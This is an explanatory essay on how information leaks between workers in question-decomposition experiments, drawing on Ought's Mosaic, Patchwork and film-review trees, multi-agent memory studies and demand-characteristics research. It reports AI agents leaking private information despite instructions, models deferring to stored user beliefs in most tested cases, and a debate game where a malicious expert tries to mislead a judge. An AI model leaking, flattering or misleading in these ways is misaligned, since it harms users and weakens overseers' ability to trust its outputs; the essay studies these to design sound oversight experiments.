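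The evidence for showing both candidate answers is mixed. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and their stated probabilities were somewhat worse. Showing both answers is probably still worthwhile in a tree, since the tree's purpose is to catch wrong answers. Putting the answers in random order removes any hint from their position, but one answer may still stand out by being longer or more careful than the other.

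The most useful check is to have someone guess the answer from the question without seeing the window. In the film-review experiment, judges who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. But Ought tested only root claims this way. The trees in its main analysis also had 158 steps in which a judge compared a smaller claim with quotations, and nobody tried to judge those claims without the quotations.

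Blind readers should be of the same kind as the workers, human or model. When Hase and colleagues took the language model's place as observer in 600 cases, they found 428 leaking explanations, 87 of which the model had missed. They also found that people and models each predict their own kind better. Each reader should see either the real wording or a neutral version. If blind readers score 55% on neutral two-option questions and 75% on the real ones, the wording accounts for 20 points, and what they know or can guess from the topic accounts for the 5 points above chance. Detecting a blind score of 60% on such questions takes about 200 guesses, so a small experiment can rule out only large leaks.

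A blind reader won't notice that mentioning the seat belt is a hint, because the question reveals where to look without revealing the answer. The only reliable way to prevent that kind of hint is to have someone who has not read the page write the question.

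## What can pass through pointers, shared notes and shared context windows?

A neutrally worded question can still leak information if it comes with a pointer to something its reader should not see. Ought introduced pointers for texts too long to paste into a question, but workers also need them for answers too long for an ordinary reply, such as a delegated essay.

### Passing on a book without opening it

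In Ought's 2018 design, a message could mix text with references to other messages. A worker might ask, "Does a car crash happen in #4?", where #4 stands for a chapter of book X. The person who receives the question sees only the symbol, and can open it or pass it on unread. One early version of the software had four commands:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| ask | Sends a subquestion to a new worker and returns the answer |
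| reply | Answers the worker's own question |
| view | Opens a pointer |
| reflect | Makes a pointer to the worker's current context |

A worker's context is everything they can see at a given moment, including the question, any notes, the answers received so far and any text they have opened.

The text behind a closed pointer can't influence a worker. Ought pointed out that a worker who acts without opening a pointer would do the same thing whatever was behind it, so software could store the action and reuse it when the pointer holds different content.

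### How "reflect" exposes the parent's view

Suppose the chapter 9 node in the car-crash tree has reported that the driver asked what his policy pays. The root worker now wants the scene node to describe one page of chapter 14.

1. The root worker types "reflect" and receives a pointer, #7, to their own context. This contains the root question, the chapter 9 answer and a pointer to the whole book.
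2. The root worker asks, "What does the driver do just before the crash in #6? See #7 for background."
3. The scene worker opens #6, which is the page they are supposed to read, and then #7. They now know about the insurance policy.
4. The scene worker finds the pointer to the book in the root worker's context and can open that too.

The root worker probably meant to be helpful, and the leak took only 22 characters.

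In Paul Christiano's *alba*, the program on which that early version was based, "reflect" instead returns a pointer to the worker, and anyone who holds that pointer can ask the worker questions. Every message also comes with a pointer to its sender, so the scene worker could ask the root worker what the overall question is even if nobody had used "reflect".

Ought also described a stronger form of the command, which turns a whole tree of workspaces into data that workers can examine. If that data includes the workspaces above the node, the scene worker can read the root worker's view without the root worker's help. Ought saw this as useful because a worker who didn't know which unit of measurement the parent wanted, for example, could look it up instead of asking.

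Ought had good reason to want some form of reflection, because without it each worker might act sensibly on what they could see while the tree as a whole went wrong, and nobody would see enough of it to notice. An experimenter can keep much of this benefit by letting workers inspect only the nodes below their own, so that the root question is never passed down.

But workers can also learn too much from the nodes below them. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for answering questions through trees, created separate pointers to each subquestion, its answer and the workspace that produced the answer. A weighing worker who receives "he asked what his policy pays" could open that workspace and read the notes that the short answer left out. If the workspace contains a pointer to chapter 9, they could also read the chapter, even though they were supposed to have no access to the book.

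### What a closed pointer still reveals

A closed pointer hides its content but not its label. In Patchwork, $a1 is the answer to the first subquestion and $w1 is the workspace behind it, so the labels tell a worker what kind of thing each pointer leads to and where it came in the sequence. A label such as #14 for chapter 14 would reveal the location of the crash. Christiano's program may give a pointer a different name in the new worker's context, which removes this kind of clue.

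The presence, number and order of pointers can also reveal information. If the search nodes return a pointer to a passage only when they find a crash, anyone who receives a pointer knows that they found a crash. A worker who is asked "Which of #1, #2 and #3 best explains a crash?" can tell that the tree has found three candidate explanations. If the root worker always lists the most likely explanation first, the order reveals that worker's opinion even after the software has renamed the pointers.

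Budgets can also leak context, because a worker who receives a simple-looking question with a very large budget can infer that the parent thinks it is hard or important. For Patchwork, Ought considered showing budgets only to the nearest power of ten, or putting them behind pointers. The purpose was to help the software recognise more situations as identical and reuse stored answers, but either change would also reveal less to the worker.

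### Brackets, chats and shared documents

Mosaic, Ought's web application, automatically exported any text that a worker put in square brackets. Ought used brackets to turn part of a message into a separate message with its own pointer, so exporting presumably made the text available to pass on. This saved workers a step, but it also removed a point at which they might have considered whether anyone else should see the text. A private note such as "[looks like insurance fraud]" could become a message that other nodes can open.

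Participants could also share information outside the tree. In the Mosaic sessions of late 2018, the seven to ten participants discussed strategy and problems in a chat, and over several sessions they built up a shared document of strategies. General advice such as "return any time you can't use" is harmless, but a note such as "the money comes up in chapter 9" would reveal part of the book to everyone at once. Ought's published lessons from these sessions don't mention information spreading through the chat, so it is unclear how much did.

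Ought at first asked participants to restrain themselves, for example by not opening too many pointers. It then switched to a "no holds barred" rule, which made the sessions simpler to take part in but left only the limits built into the Mosaic software.

Relay players kept their notes in a shared Google document, which was part of the context window because each new player was meant to read it. Relay had to protect its ten-minute limit. Its dashboard let participants look up the problems they had worked on and chat with one another, and Ought later added a way to follow a problem's progress. A programmer whose turn was over could therefore keep thinking for an hour and send an idea to the next player, who would officially have used ten minutes.

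### What a character limit can stop

Ought proposed its 400-character limit in 2018 as an alternative to stressful time limits. It also expected short messages to make the work easier to automate and to reduce certain security vulnerabilities. Ought did not propose the limit to keep answers secret, and the limit would do little to protect them.

A message of *n* characters, written with 26 letters and a space, can carry at most n × log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75 bits per character, so 400 characters can carry about 1,900 bits. Picking one of *m* equally likely options takes log₂ m bits, which is about five bits for one of thirty chapters and one bit for a choice between two answers. If the root question is whether the driver crashed for the money or fell asleep, a single letter, A or B, can pass on the answer. Banning extra characters would not stop the leak, because the sender could still put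 the favoured answer first.

A character limit can keep most of the evidence out of a node. The film reviews in Ought's 2020 experiment might run to 5,000 characters, and a judge with a 400-character limit would see at most 8% of a review that long. But somebody who has read the review can easily pass on the verdict within that limit. An experimenter who relies on character limits therefore still needs blind readers to check whether the messages give the answer away.

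Pointers undermine even the protection of the evidence if the software counts only the text of the message. For example, the reference #1 is two characters long but may give access to an entire novel.

Counting characters is hard even without pointers, as the 2020 experiment shows. Some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters in total, while depth-1 judges could read 400. Ought noted that the real difference was smaller, because part of the extra text was template wording that contained no new information.

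Only 49 of the 207 depth-2 steps had the larger limit, but they included one step from every tree. One failed step was enough to reject a tree, so the extra text could have affected any depth-2 verdict.

Equal character limits would not have made the steps equally informative either. An expert who had read the whole review wrote the smaller claims and could condense several paragraphs into a sentence, whereas the quotations had to be verbatim. A judge can therefore learn more about the review from four hundred characters of claims than from four hundred characters of quotations.

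A depth-2 tree also used much more text in total than a depth-1 tree. On average, it had 3.2 steps with quotations of up to 400 characters each and one step with up to 600, for a total of up to about 1,900. To find out whether splitting the work helps, the experimenter should also compare the tree with a single judge who reads all of that text.

### When one context window holds the whole tree

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account as it writes. A single model can write subquestions, answer them and then answer the root question in one context window. Each subanswer then comes from a worker with access to the root question and all the earlier answers, even though the result looks like a tree.

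In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how easily stray information affected a model's reasoning. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, then also ran the questions with a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | What the model sees as it works on a step | Accuracy | Loss after a wrong suggestion |
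|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) | The question and all reasoning so far | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | The question and all earlier subquestions and answers | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | Only the subquestion, including any earlier answers written into it | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Writing out subquestions in a single context led to an even larger loss than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Putting each subquestion in a separate context cut the loss by about two thirds. The rest probably remained because the suggestion was still visible when the model wrote the subquestions and when it gave its final answer. With the wrong suggestion present, the factored method was the most accurate of the three, at about 73%.

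Without a suggestion, factored decomposition was the least accurate, but the 3.8-point gap between the two kinds of decomposition doesn't measure leakage. Some of the gap comes from subquestions the model phrased so badly that nobody could answer them without more context. The model scored 79.7% when it saw a few examples and answered directly, so factored decomposition added only about two points.

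Radhakrishnan and colleagues also planted a mistake in one step of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with chain of thought, 28.7% with decomposition in one context and 33.6% with factored decomposition. This test would be useful in any decomposition experiment, because a root worker who already knows the answer can ignore a false subanswer. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the worker already knew it, since the remaining subanswers may be enough to get the question right.

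Information that leaks between steps can also be wrong, in which case it lowers the score. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), Llama 65B drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and revised the draft. In the "joint" version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft. In the "two-step" version, it answered them together in a new prompt without the draft, and in the "factored" version, it answered each question in a separate prompt.

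| Task | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy) | 60.8 | Not reported | 63.7 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Lists from Wikidata (precision) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Hiding the draft improved the results on both kinds of list. Giving each question its own prompt had little further effect on one kind and seemed to worsen results on the other. Each list task had only about 55 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. The pattern still suggests that the draft caused most of the harm, because a model tended to repeat its mistakes when they were in its context.

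Separate prompts also helped less when the questions repeated the draft's claim. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version's precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave examples of ChatGPT agreeing with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether the claim was right or wrong.

### Agents that share text and memory

Newer systems often divide work among sub-agents, copies of a model that a main agent starts for part of a task. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes a procedure in which the main agent writes an instruction and the sub-agent starts in a clean context containing it. The sub-agent resembles a node in Mosaic, but the main agent may have read far more than any Mosaic worker and can pass some of that on in its instruction.

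Other agents have no such separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that, in the agents it examined, successive tool calls leave their results in the same context. It recommends giving each call only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output, much as an operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) came closer to Ought's idea of a pointer by storing a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The root model initially receives only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that searches the text and sends slices to other models. Only a short part of any printed output returns to the root model's context.

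This keeps the root model from reading everything at once, but the model can still read any passage. Capping how much it can read per opening also doesn't limit the total. GPT-5, which served as a root model, had a context window of 272,000 tokens, enough to read a typical novel in short pieces.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to process long texts, so this freedom was not a flaw in their system, but it matters if their results are used as evidence for decomposition. On a task that requires comparing many pairs of entries, the score was 43.9 when the root model worked without sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls and 76.0 with three. On questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, the score was 88.0 without sub-calls and 91.3 with one level, so most of the 91.3 came from a single model that could search the text itself.

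GPT-5 without this system scored zero on the document questions only because the documents did not fit into its context window. The score therefore does not measure how many questions GPT-5 could answer without seeing the documents, and GPT-5 may have known some of the answers.

Shared memory is another route for leakage because one agent's notes can reach all the others. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 scenarios in which agents work for a team of people. They labelled every fact by whether the task needed it and who was allowed to know it. They compared a single agent that saw everything with teams of agents that each saw one person's data, and gave the agents private memory, shared memory, both or neither.

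Splitting the data between agents greatly reduced improper sharing, largely because the agents shared less overall. Memory helped agents leave out facts that the task didn't call for, but more information reached people who were not supposed to have it. Agents also passed on improper information more often when it looked relevant to the task. This is a problem for decomposition experiments, where the most damaging leaks are facts that help to answer the root question.

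Telling agents to keep information private is a weak safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. It also warns that free-text messages between agents can carry details the sender should have removed, and that the receiving agent can't tell which details those are. Fixed formats reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, as expected, since even a yes-or-no field can hold the answer to a two-option question.

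### Rules for the next experiment

Some of these leaks are easier to prevent than leaks through wording, because software can control which texts a worker opens.

1. Give every node a list of the pointers its worker may open, and have the software refuse all others. In the car-crash tree, the scene worker could open one page and the weighing worker nothing. The permission should belong to the node, so that a pointer from a well-meaning parent stays closed. Workers should be able to use "reflect" only on nodes below their own, and those lists should apply there too.

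2. Count opened text towards the character limit, and add up all the openings. A worker with a 400-character limit who opens a 300-character passage then has 100 characters left, however short the pointer was. The experimenter should leave out template wording that is the same for everyone.

3. Log every opening, with the node, the worker and the exact text that appeared. In Patchwork, a person who inspected a tree of workspaces could not recover which pointers somebody had unlocked. With a log, the experimenter can remove answers from workers who saw too much, and can check whether those workers did better than the others.

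4. Start every AI worker in a new context, with no shared files or memory beyond its list, and save the full prompt. The experimenter can then borrow the labels that Gupta and colleagues used: write down the facts that decide the root question, note which nodes may have each one, and search every prompt for facts in the wrong place. If the driver's insurance policy turns up in the scene worker's prompt, something has leaked.

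5. Use neutral names for files and pointers, in random order. A file called "text_07" reveals nothing, while "ch9_insurance_motive" answers the question before anyone opens it. Search nodes should return a pointer whether or not they find a crash, so that its existence reveals nothing.

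## What do workers carry from one node to the next?

A worker who takes a second node in the same tree brings whatever they remember from the first, even if the software keeps the pointers to that material closed. This contamination is hard to avoid with human workers because most interesting trees have more nodes than the experiment has people.

### Remembering the purpose and remembering the evidence

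The information a worker carries to the next node depends on where the earlier node was in the tree. Suppose the root worker in the car-crash tree asks, "What does the driver do just before the crash in this passage?" and is then assigned to answer that question. No answers have come back yet, so the root worker knows nothing about the book except that a car crashed, but they do know that the question is meant to uncover a motive. A fresh worker might reply that the driver was speeding in the rain. The root worker might also mention that the driver fastened his seat belt a moment earlier, because that could bear on the motive.

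A worker who remembers the purpose of a vague subquestion can answer it well anyway, even adding details it didn't ask for. The experiment then no longer tests whether the subquestions were self-contained. This can happen after the worker has visited any ancestor, meaning a node higher up the same branch. If some answers had already returned by the time of the visit, the worker also knows what other parts of the tree had found.

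A worker who remembers a sibling node (one with the same parent) brings evidence from it to the current node. In Ought's film-review experiment, one false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. If another step of the tree had quoted that line, a judge who worked on both steps could have rejected the claim from memory, and the rejection would have counted as a success for the tree.

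Workers can also move up the tree. For example, the person who read chapter 9 might later get the weighing node. Mosaic's scheduler probably made this common, because it resolved subquestions before their parents. When a parent was ready for more work, someone who had just answered one of its subquestions would often have been free to take it.

Small gains at each node compound. Suppose one person answers all four subquestions in the tree that scored 41%, and remembering the earlier ones raises their accuracy on the last three from 80% to 90%. The score rises to 0.8 × 0.9³, or 58%, although nobody knew any answer beforehand. Comparing workers who saw the earlier subquestions with workers who didn't would reveal the gain.

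### Teams smaller than the tree

Each of Ought's autumn 2018 Mosaic sessions had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI safety) and similar organisations. Mosaic's scheduler prevented two people from working on the same workspace at once and spread the work evenly across the root questions. Ought did not mention any rule against people returning to trees they had already worked on.

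Limiting each person to one node per tree would have halted the sessions. The second session had five root questions, so each participant would have run out of work after five turns, or seven and a half minutes at the usual 90 seconds per turn. Each SAT reading question needed at least one to two hours to work through as a tree. Even if that means total working time across all participants, one hour is 40 turns, and a group of ten could fill only ten of those turns with first-time workers.

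Ought wanted a small, "mostly persistent group" of participants who could become good at decomposing questions and improve their strategies together. Relay drew on a larger pool with fewer repeat players. Newcomers typically needed several attempts to learn to make small contributions that helped the next player, and one chain of 41 players failed to solve its problem.

Worker rotation still allows the same group to work together for months, as long as each person works on only one node per tree. But then a team of eight can finish only trees with up to eight nodes.

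Experimenters sometimes also limit how much workers' skill improves. Khan and colleagues gave each human judge 47 test questions, with no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning effects. Michael and colleagues wanted their judges to judge as well as possible, so they showed them the correct answer after every debate. Either choice is compatible with preventing contamination. Michael and colleagues also limited each judge to one question about any story, which was practical because each debate needed only one judge. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, so anyone who copies this rule should also stop people from judging a story they have debated.

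Ought's unfinished 2019 tree is at the other extreme. Only 22 people shared its 195 assignments, so at most 22 assignments (11%) can have been someone's first contact with the tree. The other 173 were not all contaminated. Some were probably returns to the same node, as when a judge comes back to read the replies to a question, and others may have gone to experts, who were allowed to know the whole text.

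Counting nodes gives a more cautious estimate. The root and its 42 subquestions make 43 nodes. If each had a judge, at least 21 of them, or about half, must have gone to someone who had already judged another node in the tree. Ought's game gave each subquestion to a different judge from the one who had asked it, but this rule alone would not have kept someone from judging two siblings.

### Ought's safeguards in 2020

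In the film-review experiment, Ought blamed contamination on its limited pool of participants and took several steps to reduce it, such as not scheduling people to the same tree more than once "when possible". The 1,552 depth-2 judgments covered 49 trees, or about 32 per tree, so having a different person make each judgment in a tree would have taken about 32 people. The same 32 people could have worked on every tree, judging one step in each.

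This number is so large because Ought asked several people about each step. At its minimum of four judgments per step, an average tree of 4.2 steps would have needed only 17 people. Ought weighed contamination against wanting more data and a steady supply of work for participants, and chose to collect more data when it could.

Ought also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded the judgments of those who said yes. This probably caught people who clearly remembered another step. But people can't tell how they would have answered without the memory, and someone may forget where an impression came from and take it for common sense. Ought's instructions about contamination became more specific during data collection, so early and late participants may have applied different standards. The write-up does not include the number of excluded judgments.

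A short quiz would be more reliable than a yes-or-no question. The participant could see four root claims, one of them from the current tree, and pick the one that the step belongs to. People who had seen only that step would sometimes guess correctly, so the experimenter would need to compare the results with those of people new to the tree. The quiz should come after the judgment so that it doesn't remind participants of what they had seen.

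Ought's strictest safeguard was that nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Software can fully enforce this rule, which keeps quotations from one version out of the other. The rule doesn't prevent contamination within depth 2. It also requires more people, because the seven or so depth-1 judges of each tree can't be among the 32 depth-2 judges.

The missed cases could matter a lot because of how Ought combined the judgments. For depth 2 it chose the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest judgment, and a threshold of 23%. Suppose eight people judge a step in support of a false claim. Seven find it convincing and say 60%, while the eighth remembers a damaging quotation from another step and says 10%. The 1st percentile is 13.5%, which is below the threshold, so the step fails and the tree correctly rejects the claim. When the root claim is true, one judge who remembers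 good evidence changes almost nothing, because the result still depends almost entirely on the lowest judgment.

Contamination would therefore have helped mostly with rejecting false claims, and the depth-2 trees rejected 24 of 25. But one careless judge could also make a tree reject a claim, and these trees rejected 14 of 24 true claims. We can't tell from the totals how much of the result came from memory. Ought published every judgment with the judge's written explanation, so someone could search the explanations for facts that were not in the judge's step.

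### A scheduling rule and its cost

A stricter rule than "when possible" would have the software check, before assigning a node, whether the person has worked on any other node of that tree or has read the source text as an expert. If so, the software would pick somebody else, or pause work on the tree if nobody is left. People could still return to their own node. Software has to apply the rule because Ought found even ordinary scheduling harder than expected when a human manager did it.

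Suppose book X has thirty chapters. The table shows how many people the car-crash tree would need with one worker per node, and with ten chapters per search worker.

| Node | Number of nodes | People under full rotation | People if search workers take ten chapters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motive | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Weighing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
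| Total | 46 | 46 | 19 |

A search worker can take several chapters because they only report whether a crash happens, so what they remember from other chapters can have little effect on their answer. By the end they have read a third of the book, so they must not take any other kind of node. A motive worker can't take several chapters, because someone who has read about the driver's debts in chapter 4 will see why the call about his policy in chapter 9 matters, while a fresh worker might dismiss it. The tree is supposed to test whether short answers from separate workers can bring those two facts together.

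With four people at every node, the totals rise to 184 and 76. An experimenter who can't find that many could use four people only at the weighing node, where a mistake does the most damage. The smaller version would then need 22 people.

Rotation doesn't add to the total work. A pool of 46 people can complete any number of these trees, with each person taking one node per tree. But rotation requires recruiting and training more people, and running enough trees at once to keep them all busy.

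Making the tree smaller can save even more. In Ought's 2019 game, the tree would have 43 nodes if the root judge used all six questions and each was answered by a judge who also asked six. In the version where the two experts agreed to explore a single path, a tree of the same depth needs only three judges, but nobody tests the branches the experts conceded.

### Fresh contexts and lasting memories

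As far as contamination is concerned, a language model with a new context is a new worker. It remembers nothing from other nodes, though it still knows the same books as every other copy. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude describes the standard interface as stateless, which means that a program has to send the whole conversation with every request. To rotate workers, the program sends only the current node's window in each request. The 184 workers in the example become 184 requests, and there are no extra people to train, pay or schedule.

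One exception is the message threads Anthropic is testing, in which its servers keep the conversation and the program sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. If a program reused the thread for another node before then, the second node would receive everything from the first.

Chat products pose a bigger risk because they can remember users from one session to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such a memory, usually a list of facts about the user that the software adds to the start of each new conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models handled these lists. When some of the stored facts were irrelevant to the user's question, they distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. When the list contained the user's beliefs and the question called for a neutral answer, the median model deferred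 to the user in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, so ordinary users should expect much lower rates.

An experimenter who pastes one node after another into a chat product could still leak context through the product's memory. After a few nodes, the product might store that the user suspects insurance fraud. A worker who has to choose between fraud and an accident at a later node would then start with a hint from the rest of the tree, even in a new conversation. Turning memory off or using a stateless interface prevents this.

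Some AI agents share a memory by design. *Memory Contagion* (2026) describes agents that store their experiences, including their evaluators' preferences, where later agents can retrieve them. The evaluators' biases spread to the later agents, and the effect was detectable when only 20% of the stored memories were biased. Authority bias did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so not everything in a shared memory influences the agents that read it. The experiments did not test decomposition trees, but they suggest that a few stored notes from other nodes could affect a worker.

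If the agents work poorly without their memory, the experimenter can save a copy of it before the tree begins and start every node from that copy. Each worker then keeps the skills it learned on earlier trees but has no memory of the current one.

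## How do the experimenters' own expectations reach the workers?

A worker with no memory of the rest of the tree can still know a lot about the experiment, such as what the staff hope to show and how they choose their questions. All participants share this knowledge, so it is present at every node, and character limits and closed pointers don't keep it out.

Suppose the weighing worker in the car-crash tree receives two short answers: the driver had hardly slept, and he had asked what his insurance policy pays. These don't settle whether he fell asleep or committed fraud. But the worker knows that the experimenters like questions a quick reader gets wrong, and doubts they would build a 46-node tree if the driver had simply fallen asleep. The worker therefore picks fraud, and the experimenters credit the tree with an answer that came from a guess about them.

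### Participants who knew the research

Stuhlmüller confirmed in a forum comment that Ought's early volunteers, from OpenAI and similar organisations, knew what amplification was and what problem it was supposed to solve. He defended this choice, saying that the experiments were meant to produce feedback on a set-up that was changing from week to week, and that scaling up sooner would have been a mistake. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it gives little evidence of how workers would do without that background.

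The participants also helped shape the experiment. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), almost all the improvements to Mosaic came from their suggestions. They also proposed norms, such as whether a worker should use up a time budget or return what was left. Once a group follows such a norm, the parent can learn something from leftover time that isn't in the written answer. Ought was confident that these participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably, but noted that this had taken practice on that specific kind of problem.

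In the 2019 game, an honest and a malicious expert competed to persuade a judge, and several of the participants' strategies relied on the game's rules. In one, the judge asked both experts which parts of each answer were likely to be misleading, which makes sense only if the judge knows that someone is trying to mislead. Ought decided to have its own staff devise the strategies from then on, choosing ones they thought would select the right answers. This should reduce overfitting to the game, but it also means that the people who write the workers' instructions have a result in mind.

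Some participants in the 2020 film-review experiment had probably also worked on the 2019 game. Ought thanked a handful of participants for many hours of work on the experiment, and at least two of them seem to have designed strategies for the game.

### What a judge can infer from the rules

Bayes' rule shows how much a judge can gain from knowing the design. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

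The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two judges read the same quotations, which are twice as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one, so the ratio is ½. A judge who assumes that most claims are true might start at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and finish at 2 to 1, or 67%, and so accept the claim. A judge who knows that the experimenters made half the claims false starts at 1 to 1 and finishes at 1 to 2, or 33%, and so rejects it.

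About half the root claims in the film-review experiment were false, but Ought's write-up does not mention whether the judges knew this. They probably didn't apply the figure strictly, since they tended to believe even false claims. The figure would also have been wrong for a single step. If a false root claim has one bad step out of about four, only around one step in eight is bad overall, and a judge who expected half to be bad would reject too many good ones.

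Knowing that exactly one of two experts is lying helps a judge even more. Suppose that expert B's reply contains a flaw four times as likely in a lie as in an honest answer. Starting from even odds, the judge can be 80% sure that B is lying, and therefore equally sure that A is honest, before reading A's reply. If A's reply also looks four times as likely to come from an honest expert, the odds that A is honest rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. Without the rule that exactly one expert is lying, the judge could learn nothing about A from B's flaw, and would be 80% sure of A's honesty based on A's reply alone.

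The judges in Ought's game were supposed to know this rule, so it was not a leak. The rule does limit what researchers can learn from the game about supervising AI systems, where both answers may be wrong.

Jokes can be a less deliberate clue. Ought, in thanking its 2019 participants, noted that they liked to sneak jokes into their malicious answers. Suppose one malicious answer in ten contains a joke, and one honest answer in a hundred does. A regular player who spots a joke can then be 91% sure that its author is the malicious expert. None of the experiments was designed to give judges that information, and a newcomer would not recognize the joke as a clue.

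### Who wrote the claims in 2020

In the film-review experiment, the experimenters' expectations could also affect the material. Ought lists as flaws that its own employees, who understood the goals, wrote the root claims, and that the same expert wrote both the claim and the tree supporting it. Ought also told the experts to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best.

This last instruction favours depth 2, even though it gives the judges no information. Depth-1 judges, who saw only quotations, had to assess claims that somebody had picked because they suited an extra layer of argument. That choice alone could explain the small lead of depth 2 over depth 1.

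A different problem arises when the same expert writes both the claim and the tree. An expert who hopes the judges will catch false claims may unintentionally make a slightly weak argument for a false claim they invented. Ought suggested that future experimenters check whether experts are worse at supporting false claims than true ones.

Ought was somewhat reassured by its mixed results, which suggested that the staff had not happened to choose a narrow set of convenient claims. This is weak evidence, because a method that gets mediocre results with the staff's help might fail without it. But the staff's mistakes also made the trees' results worse. With moderate settings (the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold), the trees wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and expert errors contributed substantially to eight of those rejections. Three of the nine false claims that the trees accepted turned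 out not to be clearly false. The experts also considered their false claims more obviously false than the judges did, so they were poor at predicting how the material would look to someone who had not read the review.

### Good subjects and bright rats

Psychologists have studied both participants who guess the hypothesis and experimenters who hope for a particular result. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) introduced the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a hypothesis to participants, from campus rumours to the procedure itself. Orne argued that participants usually want the study to succeed and try to be "good subjects".

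People who take part in experiments will go a long way to do what the experimenter asks. When Orne's group asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, the typical reply was "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" Others received 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These trials were informal and had only three or four people per group.

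A more careful study concerned sensory deprivation, in which people cut off for hours from sights and sounds report strange effects. Orne and a colleague left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The ten people in the other group were told they were only controls and had no button. Neither group was cut off from sights or sounds, but 13 of 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction the researchers had predicted, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level.

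It's hard to say which way this would bias Ought's volunteers. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey an experiment's purpose without making it obvious, and that people who are fully aware of the purpose may try too hard to be honest. Participants who had read the theory might therefore have judged the trees too strictly.

*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment in which twelve psychology students each trained five rats of the same strain to run a maze. Six students heard that their rats came from bright stock and six that theirs came from dull stock. The "bright" rats did better from the start, and their trainers reported handling them more often and more gently. Rats can't guess a hypothesis, so the expectation must have affected the results through the trainers.

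Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, disputes a similar experiment with people. Rosenthal and Fode had students show photographs of neutral faces to others, who rated them from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Students who expected an average of +5 obtained 4.05, and those who expected −5 obtained −0.95. Chow objected that these students had collected ratings under only one condition, whereas an experiment compares at least two. Chow then reran the task with 20 student experimenters and 146 raters, using photographs in which half the faces smiled and half looked sad. The gap in ratings between smiling and sad faces was 4.06 points for experimenters told to expect +5, 4.21 for those told 0, and 3.33 for those told −5. These gaps did not differ significantly.

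Chow's result is encouraging for comparing a decomposition tree with an alternative, since an expectation that shifts both conditions equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. But Chow told the experimenters only what average rating to expect, not what difference to expect between conditions. People who run decomposition experiments usually expect one condition to beat the other. Chow also acknowledged that neutral faces, being ambiguous, might be easier to influence than smiling ones. If so, experimenters' expectations are more likely to influence workers' judgments of a claim such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations" than their judgments of a sum.

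### How large are these effects?

The average effect of expectations across many studies is modest but not negligible. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, cite an analysis of 345 expectancy studies with a mean effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.33, or about 11% of the variance in the results. They warn that the first studies of a new technique usually come from its creators or supporters, as Ought's did. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately revealed a hypothesis. Responses moved towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th, but the effect varied widely between studies.

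Online surveys seem to be much less vulnerable. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political-science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them the hypothesis. They then calculated

(effect among the informed) − (effect among the uninformed).

Telling participants the hypothesis had close to zero effect on their answers throughout, even though in two experiments it raised the share who could identify the hypothesis afterwards by 14 and 19 points. Adding a $0.25 bonus for supporting the hypothesis increased the measured effect by 14 points in one experiment on Mechanical Turk and by about five points in another. The same bonus had no detectable effect on people recruited through a survey company.

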